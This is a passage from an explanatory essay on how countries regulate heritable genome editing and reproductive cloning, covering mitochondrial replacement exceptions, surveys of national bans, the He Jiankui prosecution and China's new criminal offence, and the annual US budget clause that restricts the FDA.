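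In 2016 the US Institute of Medicine took the opposite view, classifying mitochondrial replacement as genetic modification, and also as germline modification if the child is a girl, because only women pass on their mitochondria. It still cautiously supported the technique and recommended starting with male embryos. The classification therefore did not decide the policy in either country, but it could matter in American law. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve embryos with a "heritable genetic modification". On the institute's reasoning, that wording would arguably not cover a trial limited to male embryos.

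In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies, four girls and four boys, had been born after pronuclear transfer. They found that the babies' disease-causing mitochondrial DNA was either undetectable or at levels unlikely to cause illness.

Australia's cloning statute had prohibited the procedure through two bans, one on heritable alterations and one on embryos with genetic material from more than two people. A 2022 amending Act, known as Maeve's Law after a girl with mitochondrial disease, kept both bans but created licences for named techniques. Licensing begins with research and a clinical trial, and ordinary clinics cannot offer the procedure without further regulations.

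### Whether the exception weakened the ban

Schennach cites a 2023 paper in which Shoaib Khan and Katherine Drabiak treat the exception as a first step. They argue that advocates are now trying to make heritable editing of nuclear DNA acceptable too, using the same method that persuaded the British and Australian parliaments. Schennach also opposes mitochondrial replacement, and calls the British decision the first official approval of intentional germline modification. Yet the ban he recommends covers only nuclear DNA. That even an opponent of the procedure would leave it out of a ban is some evidence for Khan and Drabiak's point.

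The British statute has not changed. Ministers have used their power to make exceptions for one kind of disease, as Parliament specified, and editing an embryo's nuclear DNA for reproduction would still need a new Act. The 2005 appeal suggests that a ban without an exception would have been less stable. The appeal committee had to either refuse promising research or read the ban narrowly, and it read it narrowly. After 2008 Parliament could maintain a broad and exact ban because it had a lawful way to relax it.

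How much an exception weakens a ban depends on how narrowly the legislature defines it. Zambia's law, quoted in the tables by Baylis and colleagues, bans reproductive cloning but lets a minister exempt "any person or category of persons" from any or all of the section by notice in the official gazette. The minister must consult the regulator and respect other laws, but the clause does not limit exemptions to particular diseases or techniques, or require a vote in parliament. Colombia and Panama instead include a medical exception in the definition of the offence. A doctor there can edit first and argue later that she meant to relieve suffering or reduce a genetic defect, whereas a British clinic needs the HFEA's approval before it starts.

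Limits of this kind also matter because clinics have long promoted mitochondrial replacement for uses beyond preventing mitochondrial disease, the purpose for which Parliament approved it. They lack evidence that it works for those other uses. Emma McDonald Kennedy, summarising an investigation by the news outlet STAT in November 2026, reported that fertility clinics now routinely sell the technique in countries without regulation.

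Under the UK Parliament's amended 1990 Act, British ministers can also widen the definitions of "embryo", "eggs" and "sperm" in light of developments in science or medicine. They could use this power to bring embryo models grown from stem cells under the Act without waiting for a new Act. Few bans include both powers. The power to widen definitions also needs care, because using it makes more conduct criminal.

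### Counting the bans

An early survey of 39 countries, *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, found that 25 banned heritable editing in legislation and four in guidelines. It classed nine others as ambiguous and one as restrictive. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) covered 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant policies. Of those 96, 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted it.

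For Biopolitical Times' *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, researchers collected 126 policy documents, extracted the relevant passages and assigned each country to a category. They coded laboratory research separately from reproduction, and the results differed. Of 96 countries, 56 had no policy on editing embryos or gametes in the laboratory, 19 prohibited it, four prohibited it with exceptions, 11 permitted it and six were hard to classify. For reproduction, only three countries were hard to classify. Heritable editing is prohibited in 75 of the 78 countries with a relevant policy, which the survey describes as near-consensus. Those 75 countries make up 71 per cent of all 106 surveyed.

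Guillaume Levrier disputed the survey's categories for France, Mexico and Japan in a letter to the journal. Three of the survey's four authors replied in *Response to Levrier* (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2021) that he had misunderstood the project. They said they had read the policy texts, categorised them and "counted", and had not predicted how courts or legislatures might change a policy or studied each one in its national context. They invited corrections but said that Levrier had not documented his, relying on a report, unspecified debates in the French parliament and comments on social media.

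Their answer is a fair defence of the method, and they published the passages they relied on so that anyone could check. But some of those passages are weak support for a ban. The Mexican regulation, for example, allows research on assisted fertilisation only for sterility that doctors cannot otherwise solve, and the extract does not mention genes. Benin's clause prohibits every method of assisted procreation that the law does not list. Chile's bans "all eugenic practices" except genetic counselling. The American entry rests on the budget clause, which Congress has to renew every year. The survey counts each of these as one prohibition, the same as Canada's criminal offence. It is good evidence that governments disapprove of heritable editing, but much weaker evidence that a prosecutor in each of the 75 countries could convict someone who did it.

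### South Africa's guidelines

The finding that no country explicitly permits heritable editing was disputed in 2024. South Africa's new national guidelines on health research ethics included a section on heritable editing that set conditions such as a medical justification, informed consent, strict oversight and long-term monitoring. That October, Françoise Baylis and Katie Hasson, who had helped write the survey, argued that South Africa had apparently become the first country to permit the creation of genetically modified children.

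Guidelines cannot authorise what a statute forbids, so the dispute is about how to read section 57 of the National Health Act, headed "Prohibition of reproductive cloning of human beings". One paragraph forbids anyone to "manipulate any genetic material", including that of embryos, and the next forbids activities such as nuclear transfer. The section ends with the words that limit it to the purpose of reproductive cloning, but it is unclear whether they apply to both paragraphs or only the second. If they apply only to the second, the first bans all genetic manipulation, including gene therapy for adults and much routine laboratory work, which Parliament can hardly have meant. If they apply to both, the section bans heritable editing only if editing counts as reproductive cloning, and the Act's loose definition of that term leaves this in doubt.

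Other countries' versions of the clause confirm that its wording is unclear. Nigeria's law is nearly identical, and Baylis and colleagues classed it as indeterminate. Zambia's drafters attached "for the purpose of cloning a human being" directly to the manipulation of genetic material, so their law does not ban manipulation for other purposes. According to The Regulatory Review, Sanjay Soni of the University of KwaZulu-Natal believes that South Africa has no statute that directly addresses human gene editing. If he is right, the guidelines are the main rule on the subject, and a list of conditions looks much more like permission. In November 2026, according to Wits University, participants in a national dialogue in Pretoria were still discussing under what circumstances, if any, the country should allow heritable editing.

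## He Jiankui and the rewriting of Chinese law

In 2018 China's position was almost the reverse of South Africa's. Its guidelines forbade heritable editing, but no statute made it a crime. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, exposed this weakness when he announced the birth of the edited twins. A court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, and the legislature then created a new offence.

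### The experiment

*Making sense of it all*, an ethical analysis of the case, quotes investigators in Guangdong province, who concluded that He began organising a team in June 2016 and recruited eight couples between March 2017 and November 2018. The man in each couple had HIV, and Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had other people take the men's blood tests. It also forged an ethics approval. Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu, two Chinese bioethicists, add in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists* that He paid each couple 280,000 yuan, about $40,000, to keep the trial confidential.

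He Jiankui aimed to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. He told the Associated Press in November 2018 that his team had edited 16 of 22 embryos and had used 11 of them in six attempts before a woman became pregnant with twins. The twins, known as Lulu and Nana, were born that autumn. A third child, from another couple, was born in 2019. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) confirms the total of two pregnancies and three babies.

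People born missing the same 32 DNA letters from both copies of the CCR5 gene resist most strains of HIV. The data He Jiankui presented at a summit in Hong Kong showed that neither twin had this variant. One girl had a copy missing 15 letters and an unchanged copy, so she probably had little protection. In her sister, one copy had lost four letters and the other had gained one. Those changes should disable the gene, but nobody had studied them in people.

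The team had checked each embryo by removing three to five cells and sequencing their DNA. This could not show which edits the child would carry, because an edited embryo is often a mosaic, with different edits in different cells, and the cells removed for testing do not become part of the baby. CRISPR can also cut DNA in the wrong place. Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *The First Gene-edited Babies*, called such off-target effects fairly common. Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, concluded that He lacked the "requisite understanding of genetics and gene editing".

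### The rules in 2018

When the news broke, the Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) found no law on editing human embryos passed by the National People's Congress, China's legislature. The relevant rules came from ministries. The 2003 ethical guidelines on embryonic stem cell research allowed scientists to genetically modify embryos and grow them for up to 14 days, but not to implant them in a human or an animal. Technical standards attached to a 2001 measure on assisted reproduction banned genetically manipulating embryos for reproductive purposes. According to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, the rules on assisted reproduction also covered eggs, sperm and fertilised eggs.

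The 2003 guidelines did not clearly apply to He's experiment. They banned implanting embryos "obtained and used in research" on stem cells, and He could have argued that his embryos were never meant for such research. The standards on assisted reproduction applied much more clearly, because he edited the embryos to produce children.

Neither set of rules carried a serious penalty. The 2003 guidelines had none. Under the 2001 measure, the authorities could discipline the people responsible and fine an institution up to 30,000 yuan, about a tenth of what He Jiankui paid a single couple for their silence. The measure also mentioned prosecution under the Criminal Law, but that law did not make it a crime to create an edited baby.

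### Practising medicine without a licence

Prosecutors turned to Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes anyone who practises medicine without a medical qualification if the circumstances are serious. The maximum is three years in prison unless the offender seriously damages a patient's health or causes a death.

The lack of a qualification was easy to prove, since none of the three defendants was licensed. That they had practised medicine was less obvious, because editing an embryo is laboratory work and the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know what the team had done to them. Lei and Qiu reasoned that a clinical trial can count as a medical activity, which is a fair reading because the team recruited patients and arranged fertility treatment for them. It would also be odd if someone could escape liability by deceiving a doctor into performing the last step. On seriousness,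 the court said the defendants had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain" and had disrupted medical order.

On 30 December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, from a medical institute in Guangdong, received two years and a fine of 1 million yuan. Qin Jinzhou, an embryologist, received 18 months, suspended for two years, and a fine of 500,000 yuan. All three pleaded guilty. The health authorities also banned them for life from working in assisted reproduction.

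BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* reports the writer Shao Bowen's argument that prosecutors stretched the law, since no statute forbade what He did. Lei and Qiu accepted that the offence applied but found it "ridiculous" to reduce the first birth of gene-edited children to a case of illegal medical practice.

The larger problem is that the conviction depended on the defendants' lack of a licence. Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno, in The Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, asked what would have happened if the team had been doctors. Prosecutors would have needed another offence, such as medical malpractice, which requires a patient's death or grave harm, but harm from an edited gene might not appear for decades. A licensed fertility specialist who did what He did might therefore have committed no crime, or only a minor one such as forging documents.

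So the conviction did not establish that heritable editing was itself criminal in China. It also left open whether the edits had injured the children, and whether a scientist who edits an embryo but never transfers it is practising medicine. Because they pleaded guilty, the defendants had little reason to contest how the offence applied. Lei and Qiu also complained that the public knew the court's reasoning only from Xinhua's report, whose wording they found ambiguous.

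### New rules outside the criminal law

The first new text, the State Council's regulation on human genetic resources, appeared in May 2019. It governs the use of Chinese genetic material and data by domestic and foreign institutions, and carries administrative penalties. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* dates new and more enforceable rules on heritable editing to mid-2019. If it means this regulation, the description only partly fits. The regulation does outrank ministry guidance, but Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, trace the draft to January 2016, almost three years before He's announcement. Its drafters were mainly concerned with who controls Chinese genetic samples, not with what fertility clinics do to embryos.

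A proposal from the National Health Commission addressed the problem more directly. Caixin Global's *Lawmakers Mull Tighter Controls on Human DNA Experiments* (2019) reported that the commission wanted researchers to seek its approval before editing any cell that would end up in a human being, including embryos. That would have resembled British licensing, although the draft's penalties were only administrative.

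The legislature then added Article 1009 to the new Civil Code, which it adopted in May 2020. Under the article, medical and scientific research on human genes and embryos must follow the relevant laws and regulations, and must not "endanger human health, offend ethics and morals, or harm public interests" (translation by Xue and Shang, 2022, in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*).

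Article 1009 requires researchers to obey other rules, which gives those rules more legal weight, and adds three broad standards. It does not prohibit heritable editing by name, and it has no penalty of its own. The three standards can apply to techniques not yet invented, but a scientist cannot tell from them whether a particular experiment is lawful. While the code was in draft, the law professor Liu Jingwei told Caixin Global that the subject was too complex for a civil code and needed specific legislation.

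### The offence of implanting an edited embryo

The National People's Congress Standing Committee then added criminal penalties in December 2020 through the eleventh amendment to the Criminal Law, *中华人民共和国刑法修正案（十一）* (2020). Its new Article 336-1, in force since 1 March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a human or an animal, or a gene-edited or cloned animal embryo in a human. The penalty is a fine and up to three years in prison if the circumstances are serious, or a fine and three to seven years if they are especially serious.

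The offence requires implantation, as in the British Act of 2001, so the article does not criminalise making or editing an embryo for research. The article also covers implanting human embryos in animals, which British MPs had worried about in 2001. It does not cover an artificial womb, which is neither a human nor an animal body.

Morrison Foerster's *China to Criminalize Human Genetic Resources Violations* describes an earlier draft, from June 2020, which treated implantation as a form of illegal medical practice and punished it only when done "in violation of relevant State regulations". The final article omits both features. The offence no longer requires a lack of medical qualifications, so it applies to doctors as well as physicists. Zhu and Moreno read the amendment as still limited to illegal medical practice, but the enacted wording does not support that reading.

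Omitting the reference to state regulations made the ban stricter and harder to relax. Under the draft, relaxing the regulations would have automatically narrowed the crime, but under the final text, a doctor who implants an edited embryo with the government's approval appears to commit the same act as He Jiankui. The legislature was familiar with the more flexible wording, because it made a violation of state rules a requirement of the neighbouring new offence of illegally collecting or exporting genetic resources.

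The fourth text is an ethical guideline that a subcommittee of China's national science ethics committee issued in July 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology published it as *人类基因组编辑研究伦理指引*. The guideline strictly forbids using edited germ cells, fertilised eggs or embryos for pregnancy and birth. It describes any clinical research on germline editing as irresponsible and does not permit it "at present". Such research could be considered only after scientists have resolved questions of safety and effectiveness, society has reached a broad consensus, and regulators can supervise it strictly.

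Zou and colleagues see a shift in the government's attitude and a tone more supportive of innovation. The guideline does ask researchers to balance a "proactionary" approach, which presumes that a technique is harmless until evidence shows otherwise, against a precautionary one. But it did not and could not legalise anything, because Article 336-1 has no exception for an approved trial, even one that meets every condition. A court might excuse the doctors by holding that the circumstances were not "serious", or by relying on the word "illegally" in the offence's official name. Few doctors would risk prison on that basis, so the legislature would probably have to amend the article before a trial could go ahead.

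The table compares the rules that bear on starting a pregnancy. The rules that cover eggs and sperm carry the weakest penalties.

| Rule | What may not be used for a pregnancy | Penalty in the rule itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 measure and its technical standards | Genetically manipulated eggs, sperm, fertilised eggs or embryos | Fine of up to 30,000 yuan; discipline |
| Civil Code, Article 1009 | Whatever other rules forbid | None |
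| Criminal Law, Article 336-1 | Gene-edited or cloned embryos | Up to seven years in prison; fine |
| 2024 ethical guideline | Edited eggs, sperm, their precursors, fertilised eggs or embryos | None |

### Hard cases under Article 336-1

Suppose a scientist edits the cells that produce sperm, uses the resulting sperm to fertilise an egg, and implants the embryo. Every cell of the embryo carries the edit, although the embryo itself was never edited. A prosecutor would say that "gene-edited embryo" describes the embryo's condition, however it arose. The defence would answer that the standards on assisted reproduction listed eggs and sperm separately, so the drafters of the criminal article could have done the same. Chinese criminal law allows punishment only for acts that the law expressly makes criminal. Tian (2024) argues in *非法植入基因编辑、克隆胚胎罪疑难问题探究*, a study of difficult questions about this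 offence, that this principle excludes four kinds of conduct the article does not name.

A court could reasonably accept the prosecutor's reading here. It would find that reading much harder to accept if a doctor inseminated a woman with edited sperm, because the embryo would form inside her and nobody would implant anything. The same difficulty would arise if someone edited an embryo already in the womb. Germany avoids part of this problem by making it a separate offence to use an altered egg or sperm for fertilisation.

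The article does not define "gene-edited" either. The 2024 guideline defines genome editing as a way of making specific changes to DNA. A court that borrowed that definition might exclude older methods that insert a gene at a random place, as well as changes to the chemical marks that switch genes on and off. It is also unclear whether the article covers failed edits. By He's own count, six of his 22 embryos were not edited. Someone who implants such an embryo has exposed it to the risks of the procedure but has arguably not implanted a gene-edited embryo. The twin with one unchanged copy of CCR5 is an easier case, since the other copy had clearly been altered.

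Mitochondrial replacement probably falls outside the offence, because it neither edits a DNA sequence nor clones a person. China's rules on assisted reproduction prohibit nuclear transfer for reproduction, but without a comparable criminal penalty.

#### When the circumstances are "serious"

A Chinese prosecutor must prove that the circumstances were serious, and the article does not list which circumstances qualify. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that a single transfer, with the patient's informed consent and no resulting pregnancy, is not serious enough to be a crime. In Britain, placing a forbidden embryo in a woman is enough for the offence.

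The word also affects the length of the prison sentence. He Jiankui's case involved forged documents, deceived doctors and three births, which a court today might well call especially serious. If it found the case merely serious, the maximum would be three years, the same sentence he received under the old law. Courts can assess deception and the number of patients immediately, but they may have to wait decades for evidence of harm. If judges treated harm as the main test, the heavier penalty would rarely be available when it was needed.

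#### Private clinics

The offence applies equally in a university laboratory, a state hospital and a private clinic. Under Chinese law, however, an organisation can commit a crime only where a provision makes organisations liable. Several other articles in the same amendment provide for fines on companies, but Article 336-1 does not. Prosecutors could therefore charge the doctors and the managers who planned the procedure, but probably not the company that owned the clinic and profited from the procedure. The company would face administrative penalties, but those in the 2001 measure would be minor for a clinic that charged wealthy clients.

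#### Acts abroad

Article 336-1 contains no rule on conduct outside China, so the general provisions of the Criminal Law apply. These cover Chinese citizens abroad, but the authorities may decline to prosecute an offence with a maximum sentence of three years or less. If they read that maximum as depending on how serious the case is, a Chinese scientist who implants an edited embryo overseas can expect prosecution only in an especially serious case. The law does not cover a foreign doctor treating a foreign patient abroad.

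A scientist might also edit an embryo in Shenzhen and send it to a clinic in another country, as British MPs feared would happen with cloned embryos. China is better protected against this than Britain was in 2001, because Chinese law, unlike the English law of attempt, can punish mere preparation. Prosecutors could also try charging the scientist with illegally taking genetic resources out of the country, but they would have to show harm to public health or the public interest.

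### What Chinese scholars dispute

Chinese scholars disagree about what the new offence is meant to protect, and the answer affects how courts should read its vague terms. In *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos*, Ye defends the offence as protecting the order of medical and health management. On this view, the law targets "designing babies" while the technique is dangerous, but should tolerate the experiments needed to make it safe. Ye denies that the offence protects the human gene pool, arguing that it is unsettled whether the gene pool deserves such protection and that editing would not damage it anyway. He expects the offence to disappear once the technology is safe and society accepts it.

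Tian thinks the offence protects human genetic safety and basic bioethics as well as health. Neither scholar would apply it to laboratory experiments, but they would differ over a safe edit carried out openly in a good hospital. Ye would no longer have the main reason to punish it, while Tian could still regard it as a threat to humanity's genetic inheritance. Ye's account better explains why the legislature chose implantation as the trigger and placed the offence beside illegal medical practice. But nothing in the article makes the ban temporary. It has no expiry date, review clause or power to make exceptions, so Ye's expectation depends on a future legislature changing the law.

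Li Fenjing of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law objects to treating implantation as illegal medical practice. In *人类胚胎基因犯罪刑法规制的检讨与探索*, a review of the criminal law on embryo genes, she argues that germline editing should be a crime only if it has no medical purpose and seriously harms society. She proposes a separate offence of illegal experiments on human embryos, which would make the boundary with illegal medical practice clearer. But her test of medical purpose would have given He his best defence, since he maintained that he was protecting children from HIV.

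More recent criticism concerns the system around the article. Li Zhenkang, in *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (2026), calls the provisions vague and slow to adapt, and adds that evidence is hard to collect because the experiments are so specialised. His complaint that the law lags behind "new experiments such as CRISPR" is unconvincing, because the legislature wrote the offence in response to a CRISPR experiment. He argues more convincingly that criminal law and ethics review are poorly connected. For example, the article has no exception for approved trials.

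His survey of 1,080 people also bears on the guideline's requirement of a broad social consensus, which would not mean much among people who have not heard of the subject. Only 12 per cent of respondents in the least educated group had heard of the He case, compared with 44 per cent in the most educated group.

Liu, Shi and Xu (2024), in *He Jiankui's unprecedented offense and worrying comeback*, call China's rapid legislation a "double-edged sword" that improved the law but left it fragmented and sometimes contradictory. Shi favours a single statute like Britain's. Zou and colleagues would instead build on existing laws, because several agencies already share the work and a special statute would need its own boundary. They concede that this sharing has blurred responsibility and that the 2001 and 2003 rules have not been revised for about twenty years. Fragmentation did not stop China from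 adopting a criminal ban quickly, but it helps explain why the ban covers less than the older rules.

### The international response

The organisers of the Hong Kong summit condemned He's experiment in November 2018 and said the risks were too great for clinical trials. But they added that it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards such trials. Other scientists thought the organisers had moved too quickly from asking whether to edit to asking how.

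In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called in the journal *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. They wanted governments to promise voluntarily not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, rather than sign a treaty or ban it permanently. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted internationally, assessed the case openly and found broad support among its own people. Laboratory research and treatments for body cells would continue.

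Jennifer Doudna, another CRISPR pioneer, did not join the call, and said she preferred strict regulation to a moratorium of indefinite length. The proposed moratorium had an initial time limit and conditions for ending it, so her objection applied better to moratoriums in general. Zou and colleagues cite others who were more favourable to editing itself. The biologist Shoukhrat Mitalipov and his colleagues stressed its great potential, and the Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov wanted parents rather than scientists to decide. Governments never adopted the moratorium as a common commitment. A promise by governments to withhold approval would not have stopped He Jiankui anyway, because he had forged his approval.

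To deal with that problem, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an 18-member advisory committee in December 2018. The committee published a governance framework in July 2021. The framework sets out principles and describes how governments, research funders, journals and others can control heritable editing, but it does not ban the practice. The committee also recommended an international registry of genome editing trials and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe research.

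He's case shows how much these measures could do. A journalist broke the story after finding documents in China's clinical trial registry, but He had registered the trial only after the twins were born. A reporting channel might have exposed him sooner, because several foreign scientists had learned of his plans but did not alert the authorities. However, the WHO cannot compel a country or a laboratory to use either measure.

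In a non-binding statement at the third international summit, in London in March 2023, the organisers said that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". They said it did not yet meet the necessary standards of safety and effectiveness, and that countries lacked adequate rules to govern it.

The scientific bodies had also begun to describe the restriction as provisional. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", as Zou and colleagues note. China's ethical guideline of 2024 uses almost the same wording. Neither change permitted heritable editing, but under both the remaining obstacles were safety and public acceptance. In 2025, as new companies took up embryo editing, gene therapy organisations also called for a voluntary ten-year moratorium.

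## Penalties, jurisdiction and whether the bans have held

A voluntary moratorium binds only those who accept it. Governments have used four stronger instruments against cloning and heritable editing, and each applies to different people at a different stage.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it applies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal statute | Anyone within the country's jurisdiction | After the forbidden act, apart from deterrence | Acts abroad; acts the wording misses |
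| Licensing | Clinics and laboratories | Before the work starts | Work outside the legal definition |
| Treaty | Governments that ratify it | Once a government passes its own law | States that stay out |
| Funding restriction | People who receive public money, or an agency that spends it | When someone seeks money or approval | Private money; work abroad |

A licensing authority can act earliest. A British clinic must describe its work in advance, keep records and admit inspectors, and the HFEA can withdraw the clinic's licence without proving a crime. But someone who works in secret may have no licence to withdraw, so Parliament also set criminal penalties. Making or keeping an embryo without a licence carries up to two years in prison, and placing a forbidden embryo in a woman carries up to ten.

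The Oviedo Convention has no direct effect on scientists. It requires its members to provide "appropriate sanctions" and lets them decide what is appropriate. The European Court of Human Rights may give advisory opinions on the convention, but it cannot try anyone for breaking it. Several large states have not joined, including the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Britain thought the convention too strict about embryo research, while German critics thought it too lax about research on people who cannot consent. A country's absence from the convention is therefore a poor guide to its own law, and both Britain and Germany can imprison people for heritable editing.

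### Maximum penalties

| Country | Reproductive cloning | Heritable editing | Does the law cover citizens abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 10 years, a fine or both | 10 years, a fine or both | No |
| Australia | 15 years | 15 years | No, unless part of the offence happens in Australia |
| Canada | 10 years, a fine of C$500,000 or both | The same | No |
| France | 30 years and a fine of €7.5 million | Unclear; 30 years if it counts as organised eugenics | Yes |
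| China | 7 years and a fine | 7 years and a fine | Yes, though the authorities may decline minor cases |

France has the harshest law. Since 2004 its Penal Code has classed reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species. If a cloned child is born, the thirty-year time limit for prosecution starts only when the child reaches adulthood, which suits an offence that might stay hidden. French law is less clear about editing. The Civil Code forbids altering genetic characteristics in order to change a person's descendants, but the nearest serious crime is carrying out a eugenic practice that aims to organise the selection of people, which does not obviously cover one couple's attempt to avoid a disease.

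France also makes it an offence to provide one's own cells for reproductive cloning, punishable by up to ten years in prison. The offence expressly covers French citizens and residents who do so abroad, even where cloning is legal. This is unusual because most bans punish the scientist or doctor, not the customer.

German law generally applies to a citizen's act abroad only if the act is also a crime there. But someone in Germany who helps with an experiment overseas can be guilty under German law even if the experiment is legal where it happens. Australia punishes the import and export of forbidden embryos, and British clinics need the HFEA's authority to send any embryo abroad. Export rules are probably easier to enforce than rules on what citizens do overseas, because the evidence and witnesses are at home. Extradition usually requires both countries to treat the act as a crime, so a French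 scientist who cloned someone in a country without a ban might avoid punishment until he returned to France.

No court appears to have convicted anyone of reproductive cloning or heritable editing under any of these laws. He Jiankui went to prison for practising medicine without a licence. Convictions therefore can't show whether a thirty-year sentence deters people better than a seven-year one. The chance of getting caught usually deters people more than the length of the sentence, and the prospect of losing a medical career may deter a doctor more than either.

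### The American budget clause

The main federal barrier to gene-edited babies in the United States is one paragraph in an annual spending act. It restricts the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so it affects privately funded companies too. It is easy to confuse with the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, another budget clause, which denies federal money to research that creates or destroys human embryos but does not restrict privately funded scientists.

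Before testing a new drug or biological product on people, a sponsor must request an exemption from the FDA by filing an investigational new drug application. The trial may normally begin thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency puts it on hold. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing applications to edit embryos, a company could have filed one, waited thirty days and started the trial.

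Section 734 of Congress' *H. R. 5371*, the spending act for fiscal 2026, bars the FDA from using its funds even to acknowledge a request for an investigational exemption covering research that deliberately makes or alters a human embryo so that it carries "a heritable genetic modification". It deems the request "to have not been received", so the thirty days after which the exemption could otherwise take effect by default never begin, and adds that the exemption may not go into effect. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* cites a 2015 statement by Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, that embryo editing could not legally proceed without such an exemption. The FDA therefore cannot give a company the permission it needs for this research.

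Congress has renewed the clause every year since it first appeared in the fiscal 2016 act. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft in 2019, but the full committee restored it. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, and Congress has not passed a full-year replacement. It adopted a temporary measure that would fund the government until 11 December, according to Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026). Such measures normally carry over the previous year's conditions as well as its funding, so the clause almost certainly remains in force.

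Congress is likely to extend the clause again. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House's bill for fiscal 2027 contains the same prohibition, also as Section 734. It suggests that the prohibition may be a step towards tighter constraints, though the clause is a decade old. At the end of November, senators expected another temporary funding measure lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). If funding lapsed, the clause would probably lapse too, but the FDA could still put a trial on hold for safety reasons.

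The clause binds an agency rather than scientists, and it creates no criminal offence. It does not stop laboratory research on embryos that will not be transferred, and it does not affect Americans working abroad. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* notes that the United States has no federal statute that explicitly permits or bans work on human embryos. Some states restrict this work, while in others researchers can do it with private money.

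Someone who transferred an edited embryo in an American clinic without the exemption could still be prosecuted under general drug law. Prosecutors would have to show that the embryo, or the material used to edit it, was a drug or biological product. The FDA relies on the same theory to claim authority over cloning, and some scholars doubt it. The headline of a September report, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026), is therefore right in practice, though the illegality comes from the lack of an approval, since no law specifically bans edited babies.

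The clause also blocked mitochondrial replacement, which many regulators distinguish from editing. In February 2016 the Institute of Medicine cautiously endorsed research on the technique, but the FDA replied that the budget law prevented it from going ahead. *Overcoming bioethical, legal, and hereditary barriers to mitochondrial replacement therapy* blames the institute in part, calling it a "significant oversight" to have described the procedure as a heritable genetic modification. That is a little unfair, because Congress had chosen those words two months earlier and they fit the procedure at least when the child is a girl. The FDA would have had trouble avoiding them whatever the institute wrote.

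A clause that forbids the FDA to read an application also prevents the agency from learning from it, telling the company that its safety data are poor, or setting conditions that would make a trial acceptable. Supporters can answer that they intend this, since a detailed review would make edited babies seem like an ordinary medical product. But they have to persuade Congress to renew the clause every year, whereas a criminal statute stays in force until legislators repeal it.

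### Cloned babies that nobody could find

Three groups publicly tried, or claimed to have tried, to clone a child in the early 2000s. The best known was Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement whose followers believe extraterrestrials created humanity. In December 2002 its director, Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. The journalist Michael Guillen had agreed to arrange independent DNA tests but withdrew when Clonaid gave his experts no access to the family. He said the story might be a hoax.

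A Florida lawyer then asked a court to appoint a guardian for the child. Boisselier testified that the child was in Israel, and the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Clonaid could easily have proved its claim by letting a laboratory compare the girl's DNA with that of the woman she was supposedly cloned from. It never did, which is good reason to think that no such child existed.

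In November 2001 Severino Antinori said that he would apply to the HFEA for a licence to clone babies, according to Beliefnet, and the minister Hazel Blears told MPs that it "will not be permitted". Justice Crane's ruling a few days later meant that Antinori might not have needed a licence at all until Parliament passed its emergency Act. He claimed in 2002 that a woman was pregnant with a clone, and in 2009 that cloned children were already several years old, but he never produced one.

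Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky who had once worked with Antinori, made the most modest claims. In January 2004 he said he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, and soon afterwards he said she was not pregnant. In 2009 he told The Independent he had transferred eleven cloned embryos to four women, in a country he would not name, and that no baby had resulted. No independent scientist confirmed this account, but it is at least believable, because failure was the likely outcome.

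In these cases, some people said they were willing to break a ban, and they looked for places where the law was weak or absent. But nobody has shown that anyone broke one, so the cases are not good evidence that bans fail.

### The birth arranged through Mexico

A better-documented case involved mitochondrial replacement. A Jordanian couple had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease caused in their family by the mother's mitochondria. In New York, where he runs a fertility clinic, John Zhang moved the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg, which his team then fertilised. They transferred the embryo to her womb in Mexico, where Zhang said there were no rules. A boy was born in April 2016.

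Zhang avoided the requirement to obtain the FDA's permission, which the agency had applied to techniques of this kind since 2001. People often say he was escaping the budget clause, but the boy must have been conceived in the middle of 2015, and Congress did not pass the first version of the clause until that December. Once the clause took effect, he could not have obtained permission even if he had asked. In August 2017 the FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure and warned him about exporting embryos. Prosecutors brought no charges.

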